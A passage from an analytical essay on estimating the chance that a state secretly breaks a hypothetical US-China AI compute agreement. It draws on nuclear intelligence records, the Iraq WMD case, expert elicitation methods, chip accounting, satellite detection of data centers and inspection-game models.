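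Bollfrass judged the old estimates against what historians now believe, which is difficult to do. Israel has never admitted to having nuclear weapons, so what historians believe about its program is itself an estimate. The CIA did not identify the Israeli nuclear complex at Dimona until late 1960, at least two years after digging began, according to the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*. The West German intelligence service told its chancellor in 1974 that Israel had enough plutonium for four or five bombs, and kept that figure until 1981, when it raised it to 15. A scorer could count an estimate that is right about the country but two years late as either correct or wrong. Bollfrass's summary doesn't include his rule for such cases or the number of estimates behind the 90%.

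A narrower study with explicit scoring, *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021), examined close to 200 American assessments, written between 1957 and 1966, of whether foreign countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. Miller counted an assessment as correct if it gave odds above 50% to something that happened within the stated period, or below 50% to something that didn't. About a fifth of the judgments were too vague to score. Close to 80% of the rest were correct, but the counts in the *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* show that accuracy changed a lot over those years.

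| Years | Correct when analysts expected a country to seek weapons | Correct when they expected it not to |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 14 of 32 (44%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| 1960–66 | 43 of 51 (84%) | 92 of 105 (88%) |

In the 1950s analysts mostly erred by overestimating nuclear ambitions. They wrongly attributed such ambitions to Belgium, Canada, Italy and Japan, among others, at least twice each. Miller concludes that the analysts learned from these failures. Their assessments had already improved by 1960, before President Kennedy made proliferation a priority. The new spy satellites probably don't explain the improvement either, because they were mostly photographing other countries.

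Miller's figures for 1960–66 contain 13 underestimates and 8 overestimates, a ratio far below ten to one. Bollfrass covered a longer period and also looked at how far programs had progressed, so the two studies measure different things. An analyst should therefore not trust an accusation about a government's intentions on the grounds that agencies usually err on the low side.

### Routine estimates and rare accusations

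Analysts can be right in most of their estimates and still have a poor record on accusations, because most estimates concern states that are doing nothing unusual. By Kaplow's count, someone who said that each of the 187 NPT members had no weapons program would have been right about 178 of them, or 95%, without identifying any violators.

Bollfrass's figures also don't include how often allegations of a hidden program were wrong. Suppose an agency made 1,000 estimates, of which 900 were correct, and it made ten underestimates for every overestimate. That gives about 91 underestimates and 9 overestimates. Overall accuracy is 90% however many of the estimates alleged a hidden program, but if 200 did, fewer than 5% of those allegations were false alarms, and if only 20 did, 45% were.

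Some of Bollfrass's other findings suggest that AI would be a difficult subject for intelligence agencies. The agencies did worse on large and complex programs and on those that relied heavily on imports. China's AI industry is large and partly built on foreign chips. Their estimates were better when international inspections were stricter, even where inspectors only checked the accounts of open facilities. An agreement with weak inspections would therefore make the analysts' own judgments less reliable too.

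Competition could lead agencies to overestimate the danger. In *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a study of estimates about India and Argentina, Bollfrass found that agencies did not habitually inflate the danger unless they expected an arms race. American and Chinese officials often describe AI as a race. An analyst who uses the ten-to-one figure to correct for underestimation might therefore be correcting an error that agencies don't make when they expect a race.

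### Iraq's own history as the base rate

In November 1990, American analysts judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War, they learned that Iraq's nuclear program was far more advanced than any intelligence service had thought. The discovery influenced their estimates for more than a decade, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* on Iraq (2005), which came from an inquiry that President George W. Bush ordered.

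By the end of the 1990s, intelligence assessments of Iraq relied mostly on its record. A 1999 intelligence report to Congress, which the Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq* quotes, acknowledged having no direct evidence that Iraq had rebuilt its weapons programs since the American and British air strikes of December 1998. It still considered such activity by Iraq likely, "given its past behavior". In the terms used here, the report openly relied on a prior with no evidence added.

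The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the agencies' joint assessment before the invasion, was much more definite. It judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, had biological weapons, and probably had up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. The evidence had hardly improved, and after 1998 the CIA had no dedicated sources of its own inside Iraq reporting on these weapons. Postwar searches found no stockpiles and no sign that Iraq had tried to restart its nuclear program after 1991.

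The reference class was Iraq's own history, which was in some ways a very good match because the leader and the weapons were the same. But Saddam Hussein's incentives had changed, and no one could have learned this from his earlier record. He wanted relief from sanctions, so he destroyed his stocks after the Gulf War, but he also wanted to look strong, so he kept obstructing inspectors.

The WMD Commission calls the hypothesis that analysts drew from this history "not unreasonable." It objects that they then turned the hypothesis into a presumption and began to demand proof that Iraq did not have weapons. The effect was clearest in how they treated ambiguous evidence.

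Iraq had been trying to buy high-strength aluminum tubes. Most agencies concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges that enrich uranium, partly because they could serve that purpose and partly because Iraq was good at hiding its nuclear work. The second reason came from Iraq's history, which was already included in the prior probability that it had a nuclear program. Suppose that history justified raising the odds of a program from 1:9 (10%) to 1:1 (50%). Counting it a second time would multiply the odds by 9 again, raising the probability to 90% without any new information.

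The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, which favored the innocent explanation. Excerpts published by the Carnegie Endowment show that analysts at the Department of Energy and the State Department doubted the tubes were for centrifuges, although the Energy Department still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, other analysts called this a cover story. A government would probably say the same whether or not it was true, so the statement had a likelihood ratio near 1 and should not have changed anyone's assessment.

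Analysts also came to treat missing evidence as a sign of successful concealment. Bayes' rule does not allow both a sighting and its absence to raise the probability of a violation, because the prior is always the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how probable each result is:

P(V) = P(V | E) × P(E) + P(V | no E) × P(no E).

With the satellite images from the example agreement and a 10% prior probability of a violation, there is an 11.4% chance of a sighting, which would raise the probability to about 53%, and an 88.6% chance of no sighting, which would lower it to about 4.5%. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is the original 10%. An analyst who expects a state to hide its work can say that an empty search lowers the probability of a violation only slightly, but not that it raises that probability.

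From 2001 through 2002, the United States more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites. The analysts who read the images did not know this, and they concluded that activity had increased when they may only have been seeing more images. Analysts could easily repeat this mistake with data centers, because the number of unlisted data centers sighted, like the number of export-control cases, would depend partly on how hard someone looked.

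The other mistake, which the commission calls layering, was to build one judgment on another without accounting for the uncertainty in the first. A senior analyst of chemical weapons was coming to believe that Iraq had little of a chemical program, until a source code-named Curveball described mobile biological weapons laboratories. The analyst reasoned that if Iraq was hiding a biological program, it was probably hiding a chemical one too, but Curveball had fabricated his account. In the example agreement, an analyst might be 80% sure that a building is a data center, 80% sure that a data center there would be training a large model, and 80% sure that such a model would exceed the threshold, which makes the chance that all three are true only 51%.

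### A defense of the Iraq judgment

In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), the political scientist Robert Jervis argues that better methods would have made the agencies less certain but probably would not have changed their conclusion. In his view, the case against Saddam would have met the standard of proof in a civil court, but not the higher standard of a criminal trial. No one, including opponents of the war and analysts in the Arab world, had proposed the explanation that most people now accept, and it is hard to show that this explanation fit the available evidence any better than the agencies' did. The Wall Street Journal's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets* quotes him as calling the prevailing view "very plausible, much more so than the alternatives".

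The defense is persuasive about the prior. An analyst who gave Iraq a 70% chance of having hidden weapons would expect to be wrong in three such cases out of ten, so the failure to find weapons does not prove that 70% was unreasonable. But 70% would not have justified how confidently the agencies wrote. They did admit that they knew less about Iraq's nuclear program than they had before the Gulf War, but they did so on page 13, after stating twice that Iraq was rebuilding it.

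Jervis's point about the available evidence is less secure, because the prior had helped determine what evidence was available. Several human sources said before the war that Iraq had no such weapons, but intelligence officers dismissed their claims as disinformation or did not pursue them. The innocent explanation might have fit the evidence better if the officers had kept looking for people who could support it.

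A similar sequence could easily follow the first proven violation of an AI agreement. If China hid a training run in the third year, American analysts would be right to start from a higher estimate of the probability of cheating in the eighth. They could guard against repeating the mistake analysts made about Iraq by writing down, before any new evidence arrived, what findings would lower that estimate.

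### Analysis of competing hypotheses

After the failures over Iraq and the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress required American intelligence agencies to use structured methods of analysis. One of the best known is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer devised. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process".

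The method has eight steps. The analyst lists every plausible explanation and the relevant evidence, then makes a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. In each cell, the analyst rates how consistent the evidence is with the explanation, often from −2 for highly inconsistent to 2 for highly consistent. The analyst then removes rows that do not help distinguish the explanations, adds up only the negative ratings for each explanation, and tentatively prefers the one whose total is closest to zero. The last three steps are to check whether the result depends on a few doubtful items, report the conclusions, and name future signs that would change them.

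Applied to the unlisted Chinese building, with invented evidence and ratings, the table might look like this.

| Evidence | Undeclared run above the threshold | Permitted but secret military project | Clerical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A data center is missing from the inventory | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Soldiers guard the site | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| China refuses a visit | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Sum of negative ratings | 0 | 0 | −3 |

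The method ranks clerical failure as the least likely explanation and leaves a permitted secret project and a prohibited run tied. If states start ten permitted secret projects for every prohibited run, and the evidence fits both equally well, the odds are still 10 to 1 in favor of the permitted project, but the table has no place to enter that ratio.

The images in the first row had a likelihood ratio of 10 because compliant states seldom have secret military data centers or make large clerical errors. But once an innocent explanation has its own column, it fully accounts for the building, so the row no longer distinguishes between the columns and the analyst removes it. The analysis then also leaves out how rare the innocent explanations are, which is another base rate.

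Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, object that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) ignores supporting evidence. Because ACH counts only negative ratings, an explanation with four ratings of 2 and one of −2 loses to one with four ratings of 0 or 1 and one of −1. They also point out that the method does not ensure that analysts consider base rates.

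Researchers tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts, randomly assigned to two groups of 25. One group had just been trained in ACH and had to use it, while the other could use any method. All of them read about a region where four tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They learned how common 12 traits were in each tribe and which of those traits a detained man had, then estimated the probability that he belonged to each tribe. Bayes' rule, treating the traits as independent, gives 8%, 15%, 46% and 31% for the tribes in the same order.

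The ACH group's answers missed these figures by an average of 26 percentage points and the other group's by 21. Random answers would have missed by 33. The difference between the groups could easily be chance, so the experiment does not show that the method does harm, but it gives no sign of a benefit. Both groups also gave probabilities that added up to far more than 100%, averaging 177% for the ACH group and 154% for the other.

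ACH did help analysts judge the evidence. When they rated how useful each trait was for identifying the man's tribe, the ACH group's ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with the correct values, compared with 0.17 for the group that did not use ACH. In the aluminum tubes case, a table with a column for rockets might well have made analysts notice that the tubes fit rockets better, which would have improved their likelihood ratio. But better judgments of the evidence did not lead the British analysts who used ACH to better probabilities, even though the researchers had given them the base rates.

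The experiment is limited because its analysts had an average of only 14 months' experience and real cases do not come with a list of exact percentages. Earlier evidence is mixed. Mandel and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment in which ACH reduced the tendency to favor one's first hypothesis among non-analysts but not among analysts.

Simple arithmetic improved the analysts' accuracy more than the method did. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's four answers to add up to 100%, the average error fell from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9. Averaging the answers of about three analysts was enough to get most of this further gain, although much of the gain would have occurred even with random answers, because averaging cancels out extremes.

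### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

If averaging helps, giving more weight to better experts might help further. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to do this in the 1980s. Colson and Cooke explain in *Expert Elicitation* that experts answer both target questions, which nobody can answer yet, and calibration questions, whose answers the organizers know.

Each expert answers every question with a range instead of a single figure. The range typically consists of a best guess, a low value that the truth has only a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that it has only a 5% chance of exceeding. If an expert is well calibrated, about two of the true answers to 20 calibration questions should fall outside the ranges, and the chance of 10 or more falling outside is less than 1 in 100,000.

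The organizers then calculate two scores for each expert, which Hanea and Nane's *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* calls calibration and information. Calibration measures how well the true answers fit the expert's stated probabilities. Information rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can be right by giving a wide enough one. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration is too poor can receive a weight of zero. The final answer to each target question is the weighted combination of the experts' distributions.

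For the example agreement, a suitable target question would be "In how many of 100 similar agreements would a party secretly exceed the threshold within five years?" If three experts' distributions had averages of 3, 10 and 40, equal weights would give a prior of about 18%, which the satellite images would raise to 68%. If the experts' answers to the test questions instead gave them weights of 0.6, 0.4 and zero, the prior would be 5.8% and the posterior 38%.

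Weighting experts by their performance usually seems to improve the results. Colson and Cooke report that, across 33 applications from 2006 to early 2015, fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, and performance-weighted combinations were generally more accurate and informative than equally weighted ones. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) compared ways of turning the experts' answers into a single prediction. Compared with a plain average of best guesses, combining the experts' full distributions improved predictions by 29% with equal weights and by 58% with performance weights.

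These tests depend on calibration questions because the answers to the target questions seldom become known in time. The tests show that experts who do well on some questions from their field tend to do well on others, but not that this holds for a question as different as whether a government will cheat.

Researchers at the University of Melbourne developed another procedure, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Each expert first researches the question and privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies within that range. The group then sees all the answers without names and discusses why they differ. Everyone privately estimates again, and the organizers average the second answers. They can also use test questions to weight these answers, which combines the two approaches.

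The private first round would have been useful in 2002. The WMD Commission found that the trouble over Iraq was that most analysts thought the same thing, not that they were unaware of one another's views. Written first estimates would at least have shown whether, say, 20 analysts who all gave 90% had reached that figure independently or moved toward it after hearing one another. They would not have helped if all 20 had started from the same mistaken reading of 1991.

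### Test questions for an AI agreement

According to *Expert Elicitation*, a calibration question has to come from the experts' field and have a known true value. For AI agreements, questions about hardware are easy to write. Organizers could show experts an old satellite image of a data center and ask how many megawatts it used a year later, or ask how many servers a court eventually found that a smuggling ring had shipped. If the United States and China held joint exercises in hiding a data center, those would supply more questions.

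But such questions test whether someone can recognize a violation, so they are suited to testing experts who estimate likelihood ratios. An engineer who is excellent at interpreting evidence about cooling equipment may have poor judgment about the Chinese leadership. If the engineer's test score also determined the weight of their opinion on the prior, the method would give the most influence over the prior to someone poorly qualified to estimate it.

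Questions about willingness to cheat have to come from history. Organizers could describe a declassified case without naming the country and ask how probable it was that the government had a secret program. They could also ask for totals, such as how many of the 32 American predictions of nuclear ambition in 1957–58 were correct. Specialists would recognize the famous cases, so obscure ones would be more useful. Even then, the questions would test how well experts understand nuclear decisions made decades ago, and that skill may not carry over to AI, which is the reference class problem again.

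Testing experts on events in the near future avoids the problem that they might recognize past cases. Experts could predict in early December whether each of the six companies in the White House Accord will have hired an outside auditor by December 31, and the organizers could score the predictions within weeks. This would be a fair test of how well experts judge company promises, but a much weaker test of how well they judge states.

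### Forecasters and base rates

People who assess uncertainty for a living can still be bad at it. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Friedman analyzed more than 60,000 probability judgments by nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials shared biases that are common among the public, including overconfidence, and two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. But Mandel and colleagues cite earlier work that found intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident, so pulling every expert's estimate toward 50% would be a mistake.

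The advice to start from a base rate usually comes from forecasting tournaments. The Good Judgment Project won a tournament on geopolitical questions that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. It gave some of its volunteers less than an hour of training, which included finding a class of similar cases for each question and using the frequency of the event in those cases as a first estimate. Trained forecasters' errors were about 6 to 11% smaller than those of untrained ones. The training also covered several other techniques, so the improvement can't be credited to base rates alone.

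Miller's data allow a more direct comparison. He used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. For countries that the agencies had singled out as intelligence targets, the analysts of 1957–58 scored 0.520, while forecasting the base rate every time would have scored 0.243. In 1960–66 the analysts scored 0.065 and the base rate 0.230.

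A base rate would have cut the early analysts' errors by more than half, but a few years later it would have been much less accurate than the analysts. The comparison somewhat overstates the base rate's accuracy, since it uses each period's own frequency, which nobody knew in advance. The first analysts to judge compliance with an AI agreement will have a new subject and little feedback, so they will be more like the analysts of 1957 than those of 1966. That is a reason to give more weight at first to rates borrowed from older treaties than to experts' instincts, even though the borrowed rates fit poorly.

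A tournament could also ask directly about compliance, such as whether China will carry out an undeclared run next year, but organizers could score forecasts only against what becomes known. Suppose a forecaster thinks a violation has a 10% chance of happening and a 30% chance of being discovered if it does. The forecast with the best expected score is 3%, because the organizers will record "no" for every violation that stays hidden. The analyst would have to divide that 3% by the detection probability to get a prior, as with a clean compliance record, and would need the forecasters to estimate the detection probability separately.

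## Evidence that can be produced before any violation occurs

Before anyone cheats, governments can study how likely inspectors are to find a violation, which forecasters otherwise have to guess. They can work out how a state might break the agreement and whether it has enough chips to do so, then test whether monitors would notice. This work can rule out some kinds of cheating and gives analysts better likelihood ratios for later evidence, but it doesn't show how often states cheat.

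### Routes to an undeclared run

The IAEA uses acquisition path analysis to plan its inspections. For each state, analysts list the technically plausible ways of getting material for a nuclear weapon, break each one into steps, and estimate how long the steps would take. They also identify the signs each step would leave. A state with a nuclear power plant might remove spent fuel and extract plutonium from it at a secret site. The plant would have less spent fuel than its records show, and the extraction would release radioactive krypton gas. A state that enriched uranium in secret would leave uranium particles and evidence of specialized purchases.

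The agency can then concentrate on the routes that a state could complete fastest. It doesn't judge whether the state intends to take any of them, so the ranking doesn't show how often states take each route. Two states with the same reactors and laboratories would get much the same list, even if only one of them wanted a bomb.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten divide AI verification into separate problems that can serve as a list of routes for the example agreement.

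| Route | Main steps | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| Use a declared data center | Train on monitored chips and falsify the logs | Power or network readings that do not fit the declared work, or a different result when inspectors rerun it |
| Divert new chips | Remove chips between the factory and the data center, then install them elsewhere | Gaps between production, packaging and delivery records |
| Use existing chips left off the inventory | Omit chips from the first declaration, then power and cool them in secret | Sales records, cooling equipment, electricity use, or a whistleblower |

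Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden existing chips to be the hardest problem as the compute threshold falls. Inspectors have to search for these chips without being told that they exist. By contrast, they can watch a declared data center continuously and shut it down if necessary. New chips are also fairly easy to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced ones and only three firms make the memory they need.

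An analyst with photographs of an unlisted Chinese building can use the list of routes to decide what else to look for. If the building houses a secret training run, its operators had to get chips from somewhere, and it draws a predictable amount of power. The analyst can check the chip supply and the power draw separately, and each sign has its own likelihood ratio.

The list also shows which routes are too slow to matter. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposed agreements that would prohibit training above a fixed limit, set between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. The table assumes that each hidden chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed.

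| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^27 | Power and outward signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 days | 290 days | About 100 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 8 years | About 10 megawatts, with large cooling towers |
| 1,000 | 290 days | 79 years | About 1 megawatt, with ordinary air-cooled chillers |
| 100 | 8 years | 790 years | Fits in a 12-meter container |

A state that wanted to cross a threshold of 10^27 FLOP within a year would need about 80,000 chips, compared with about 800 for a threshold of 10^25. The threshold that negotiators choose therefore determines how large a secret site has to be. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, few enough for a large intelligence agency to examine one by one. But millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a 100-chip site.

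### Counting chips

Physical accounting starts with the number of chips made and subtracts those with known owners. By the count Koopmanschap and Barten use, researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, or 78%. Of the other 4.5 million, they attribute 1.12 million to China. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

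This limit is too high to rule out a serious violation. A million chips could perform 10^27 operations in about a month. To rule out a secret run of that size spread over a year, accountants would have to reduce the unexplained stock to below 80,000 chips, or 0.4% of the total. Smuggling makes this harder. Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China alone is 660,000 H100-equivalents.

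Knowing who owns a chip is different from knowing where it is. Researchers traced 78% of chips to an owner but identified the buildings that house only 15% of them, although they looked only for large sites. A company could truthfully report that it owns 50,000 chips and still let its government use them for a secret run.

Even perfect accounting would only limit a state's capacity to cheat. It would not give the probability of cheating, because a state with no hidden chips can still misuse a declared data center. Suppose an analyst starts with a prior of 12.8%, the pooled rate from older treaties, and thinks that 60% of violators would build a secret site while the rest would use a declared one. If accounting then proved that China had no chips for a secret site, the probability would fall to about 5.5%, assuming that no government that would have built a secret site switched to a declared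 one. If all of them switched, the probability would stay at 12.8%.

### Measuring hits and false alarms

The likelihood ratio for the satellite images is calculated from an invented hit rate of 60% and an invented false-alarm rate of 6%, but governments could run trials to measure both rates.

A useful trial of a monitoring system has to include innocent cases as well as guilty ones, so that it measures false alarms as well as detections. In 1979, US Defense Secretary Harold Brown described a scale that graded monitoring only by its chance of detecting a violation, with 90% or more counting as "high confidence". O'Neill (1991) objects in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* that anyone can get a perfect score on such a scale by declaring a violation every time.

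The strictness of the monitors also has to be recorded. Suppose a program that searches satellite images flags 90% of secret data centers and 9% of ordinary buildings, or 60% and 2% on a stricter setting. A secret data center is then 10 times as likely to be flagged as an ordinary building on the first setting (a likelihood ratio of 10), and 30 times as likely on the stricter one. But the stricter setting misses four times as many secret data centers, so a search that flags nothing is weaker evidence that there are none.

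Governments have long tested inspection procedures before and after negotiating treaties. In the late 1980s, countries working on the Chemical Weapons Convention practiced inspections at their own chemical plants and military bases. After the British exercises, officials concluded that a host could cover sensitive equipment and still give inspectors enough access to be useful, and the convention adopted this approach. The exercises tested procedures and helped negotiators write the rules, but they did not show what share of hidden weapons an inspector would find.

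The test-ban organization held a much larger exercise in Jordan in late 2014. Inspectors spent about five weeks searching almost 1,000 square kilometers near the Dead Sea for signs of a simulated nuclear explosion. An exercise on this scale is a good test of equipment and teamwork, but it is only a single trial, and even a success would be compatible with a detection probability as low as 5%.

Planted test cases are cheaper, so organizers can repeat them. In 2015, news organizations reported that US government testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The screeners caught about 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 12%. They did not know when they were being tested, so the tests measured their everyday attention as well as the performance of their machines.

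A similar program for the example agreement would need few secret sites. If searchers found all 14 of 14 planted data centers, an analyst could be 95% confident that the probability of detecting such a site was above 80%. Showing with the same confidence that the false-alarm rate was below 1% would take 299 ordinary buildings with no false alarms, but these already exist and would not have to be built for the test.

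Some false-alarm rates can be estimated before any violation occurs. Koopmanschap and Barten report that about 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. A 10-megawatt data center can fit into about 2,000 square meters and would normally have several. If nearly all such data centers have towers, seeing one on a building in this size range has a likelihood ratio of about 33 in favor of a data center over an ordinary commercial building. A search of a million buildings in this range would still find about 30,000 with towers. Most of those towers would be small rooftop units, which an analyst could discard because a data center's towers are usually taller and stand on the ground.

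The public trials on AI data centers in 2025 and 2026 have been modest. The program that searches satellite images missed only sites of 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts, but one of them was a university cluster that nobody had tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10-megawatt limit for reliable detection is based on this single analysis.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares satellite images of two large sites, in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates, with what their owners had announced. The images contradicted parts of the announcements, so satellite imagery could be useful for checking declarations. But the researcher already knew where both sites were, so the study did not test whether imagery can be used to find a data center.

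The Federation of American Scientists report also explains why results from American sites may not carry over to China. Its list of visible features comes mainly from American data centers, and these features vary. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, and in hot countries the electrical substation may be too. A very large building with nothing but trucks around it is probably a warehouse, so an obvious way to hide a data center would be to make it look like one. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, researchers whom the report cites as skeptics, argue that images reveal little about the number or type of chips in a building.

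It is harder to judge whether cooperative trials predict performance against a determined state. O'Neill notes that seismologists tested their methods on nuclear explosions that nobody had tried to conceal, so a realistic estimate would also need a physical model of the concealment. A state hiding a real training run could spend years on concealment, and it would probably not reveal its best methods in a joint exercise. That would make the measured detection probability too high. But the searchers would also hold back, because intelligence agencies protect their best sensors and sources, and that would make the measured probability too low.

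False-alarm rates from exercises should carry over to real monitoring better than detection rates do, since owners of ordinary buildings such as supermarkets don't try to confuse satellites. A hostile state could still build decoys to wear out the inspectors. Organizers can make the detection rate more realistic by paying the hiding team for each week its site stays undiscovered.

### The inspection game

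Incentive models can supplement trials of what monitors can see by addressing whether a state would risk cheating. The simplest such model is an inspection game. Suppose the United States decides each year whether to inspect China, and China decides whether to cheat, without either seeing the other's choice. An inspection costs the United States k and detects a violation with probability d, and catching a violation is worth v to the United States.

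If China cheats with probability q, an inspection is worth q × d × v − k to the United States on average. When this is positive, the United States should always inspect. But if it always inspects, and the penalty is severe enough, China should never cheat. When the value is negative, the United States should never inspect, and then China should always cheat. Neither situation is stable. The only stable outcome is the one in which inspecting is worth exactly what it costs, so that q × d × v = k and

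q = k / (dv).

With k = 1, v = 50 and d = 0.8, the cheating rate is 1/40, or 2.5%. Using that rate as the prior gives a posterior of about 20% after the satellite images.

A trial might supply d and a budget might supply k, but v, the value of catching a violation, is a guess. If v is 10 instead of 50, the cheating rate is 12.5% and the posterior is 59%. If v is 200, the cheating rate is 0.6% and the posterior is 6%. An analyst who borrows a rate from old treaties can argue from past cases, but an analyst who uses this method would have to argue about how many inspections a discovery is worth.

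China's own gains and losses do not appear in the formula for its cheating rate. They instead determine how often the United States inspects. If China gains g when cheating succeeds and loses L when it fails, the United States inspects with probability g / (d(g + L)). With g = 10 and L = 30, that is about 31%. Tripling the penalty L to 90 lowers the inspection rate to 12.5% but leaves the cheating rate at 2.5%, because the United States responds to the heavier penalty by inspecting less.

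These results depend on the two sides choosing at the same time. If the United States could commit in advance to inspecting 32% of the time, China would lose by cheating, and the predicted rate of cheating would be zero. If the agreement allowed inspections only 20% of the time, China would always gain by cheating, and the predicted rate would be 100%. With the same payoffs, the model gives 0%, 2.5% or 100% depending on the inspection rules, so it is much more useful for choosing those rules than for setting a prior.

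### Better monitoring and more doubt

American officials in the early 1980s wanted verification that would leave little doubt about Soviet compliance. O'Neill used a more elaborate game to show that a better monitoring system can leave more doubt. In his game, the observer doesn't know how much the other side would gain from cheating, and its monitoring gives a signal of guilt or innocence that may be wrong. The table compares two monitoring systems from one of his examples.

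| | Original system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a guilty signal if there is a violation | 30% | 76% |
| Chance of a guilty signal if there is none | 20% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio of a guilty signal | 1.5 | 7.6 |
| Probability of a violation before any signal | 53% | 12% |
| Probability after a guilty signal | 63% | 50% |
| Probability after an innocent signal | 50% | 3% |

A guilty signal from the improved system is five times as strong as one from the old system, but it leaves the observer less sure that a violation occurred. The other side knows about the improvement and cheats much less, so the prior odds of a violation fall more than fivefold. The observer is still better off, because violations are rarer and an innocent signal is now very reassuring.

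O'Neill's result means that analysts can't always treat the prior and the likelihood ratio as separate. If the example agreement added monitors to every chip, an analyst who raised the likelihood ratio but kept the same prior would accuse too readily. But the fall in the prior isn't based on a record of past violations either. The drop from 53% to 12% follows from the motives and payoffs that O'Neill assumed, and he writes that his model is for insight, not numerical predictions.

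Better monitoring can even increase cheating. In another of O'Neill's examples, an improved system raises cheating from 12.5% to 14.3%. The improvement helps most when the observer waits for strong evidence, so the observer becomes slower to accuse and the other side cheats slightly more often. An analyst who says that China would never dare to cheat under such good monitoring is therefore making a claim about Chinese incentives, which needs its own support.

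### A design target in place of a rate

Monitoring organizations usually publish detection goals long before they have results, and modelers can easily treat a goal as a measurement. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) model whether AI will help states hide nuclear programs. They score states' ability to hide at 20 and monitors' ability to detect at 50, and let both scores grow over time. The gap between the scores determines the detection probability.

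To decide how strongly the chance of detection depends on that gap, they use the IAEA's goal of a 90% chance of detecting the diversion of a significant amount of nuclear material. They take this to imply that monitors would miss about 10% of undeclared enrichment. But that goal covers only declared material, and inspectors caught only one in seven weapons efforts at secret sites.

Allison and Herzog assume that states begin secret weapons programs at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years. Over ten years, the expected number is 0.5, of which monitors would miss 0.05 if they had a 90% chance of detecting each program and 0.43 if they had a one in seven chance. With today's assumed gap of 30 points, their formula gives a chance of less than 1 in 100,000 that a secret program goes undetected, so almost all the risk in their slowest scenario comes after year six.

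Allison and Herzog describe the model as a way to structure thinking, not as a prediction. They also find that the setting they took from the 90% goal has little effect on their results, while the speed at which AI improves matters much more. Their comparisons between scenarios may be useful even if the detection probabilities are wrong.

The rate of 0.05 has a similar problem. One argument for it rests on a judgment that about ten capable states might each have a 0.5% chance a year of starting a program. Another is that, of the secret efforts uncovered between 1991 and 2024, two began in that period, which gives about 0.06 a year. This figure counts only the efforts that were discovered. Adjusted for imperfect detection, it becomes 0.065 a year if monitors find 90% of programs, but about 0.4 if they find one in seven. The low estimate for attempts therefore depends partly on assuming a high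 rate of detection.

The secretariat of the example agreement would probably announce its own detection goal. Suppose it aimed for a 90% chance of detecting a secret run, with false alarms in 6% of innocent cases, and then found nothing. An analyst who assumed the secretariat had met this goal would lower the probability of a secret run from 10% to about 1%. But if the true chance of detection were one in seven, the probability should fall only to about 9%.

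### Would anyone find a secret AI project?

The AI Futures Project, an American research nonprofit, has made the most detailed public case that a large secret project would fail. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes a deal in which the United States and China slow AI development and inspect each other's data centers. The group calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction".

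In the scenario's first year, data center owners and chipmakers declare their large purchases and sales, and analysts compare the lists. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) puts the share of computing power that can't be traced to its final location at about 1%. Satellite images help to find half of that, and governments offer cash and amnesty for the rest. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, gives a hidden share of 1.5% in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the plan, say that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centers that governments could declare. These figures all come from the same project, so their similarity is not independent confirmation.

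A hidden share of 1% is also a large number of chips. By Hamamoto's figures, 0.001% of the scenario's computing power is about 2,800 H100-equivalents, so 1% is about 2.8 million. That many chips could perform 10^27 operations in about ten days, so a state hiding them could violate the example agreement repeatedly.

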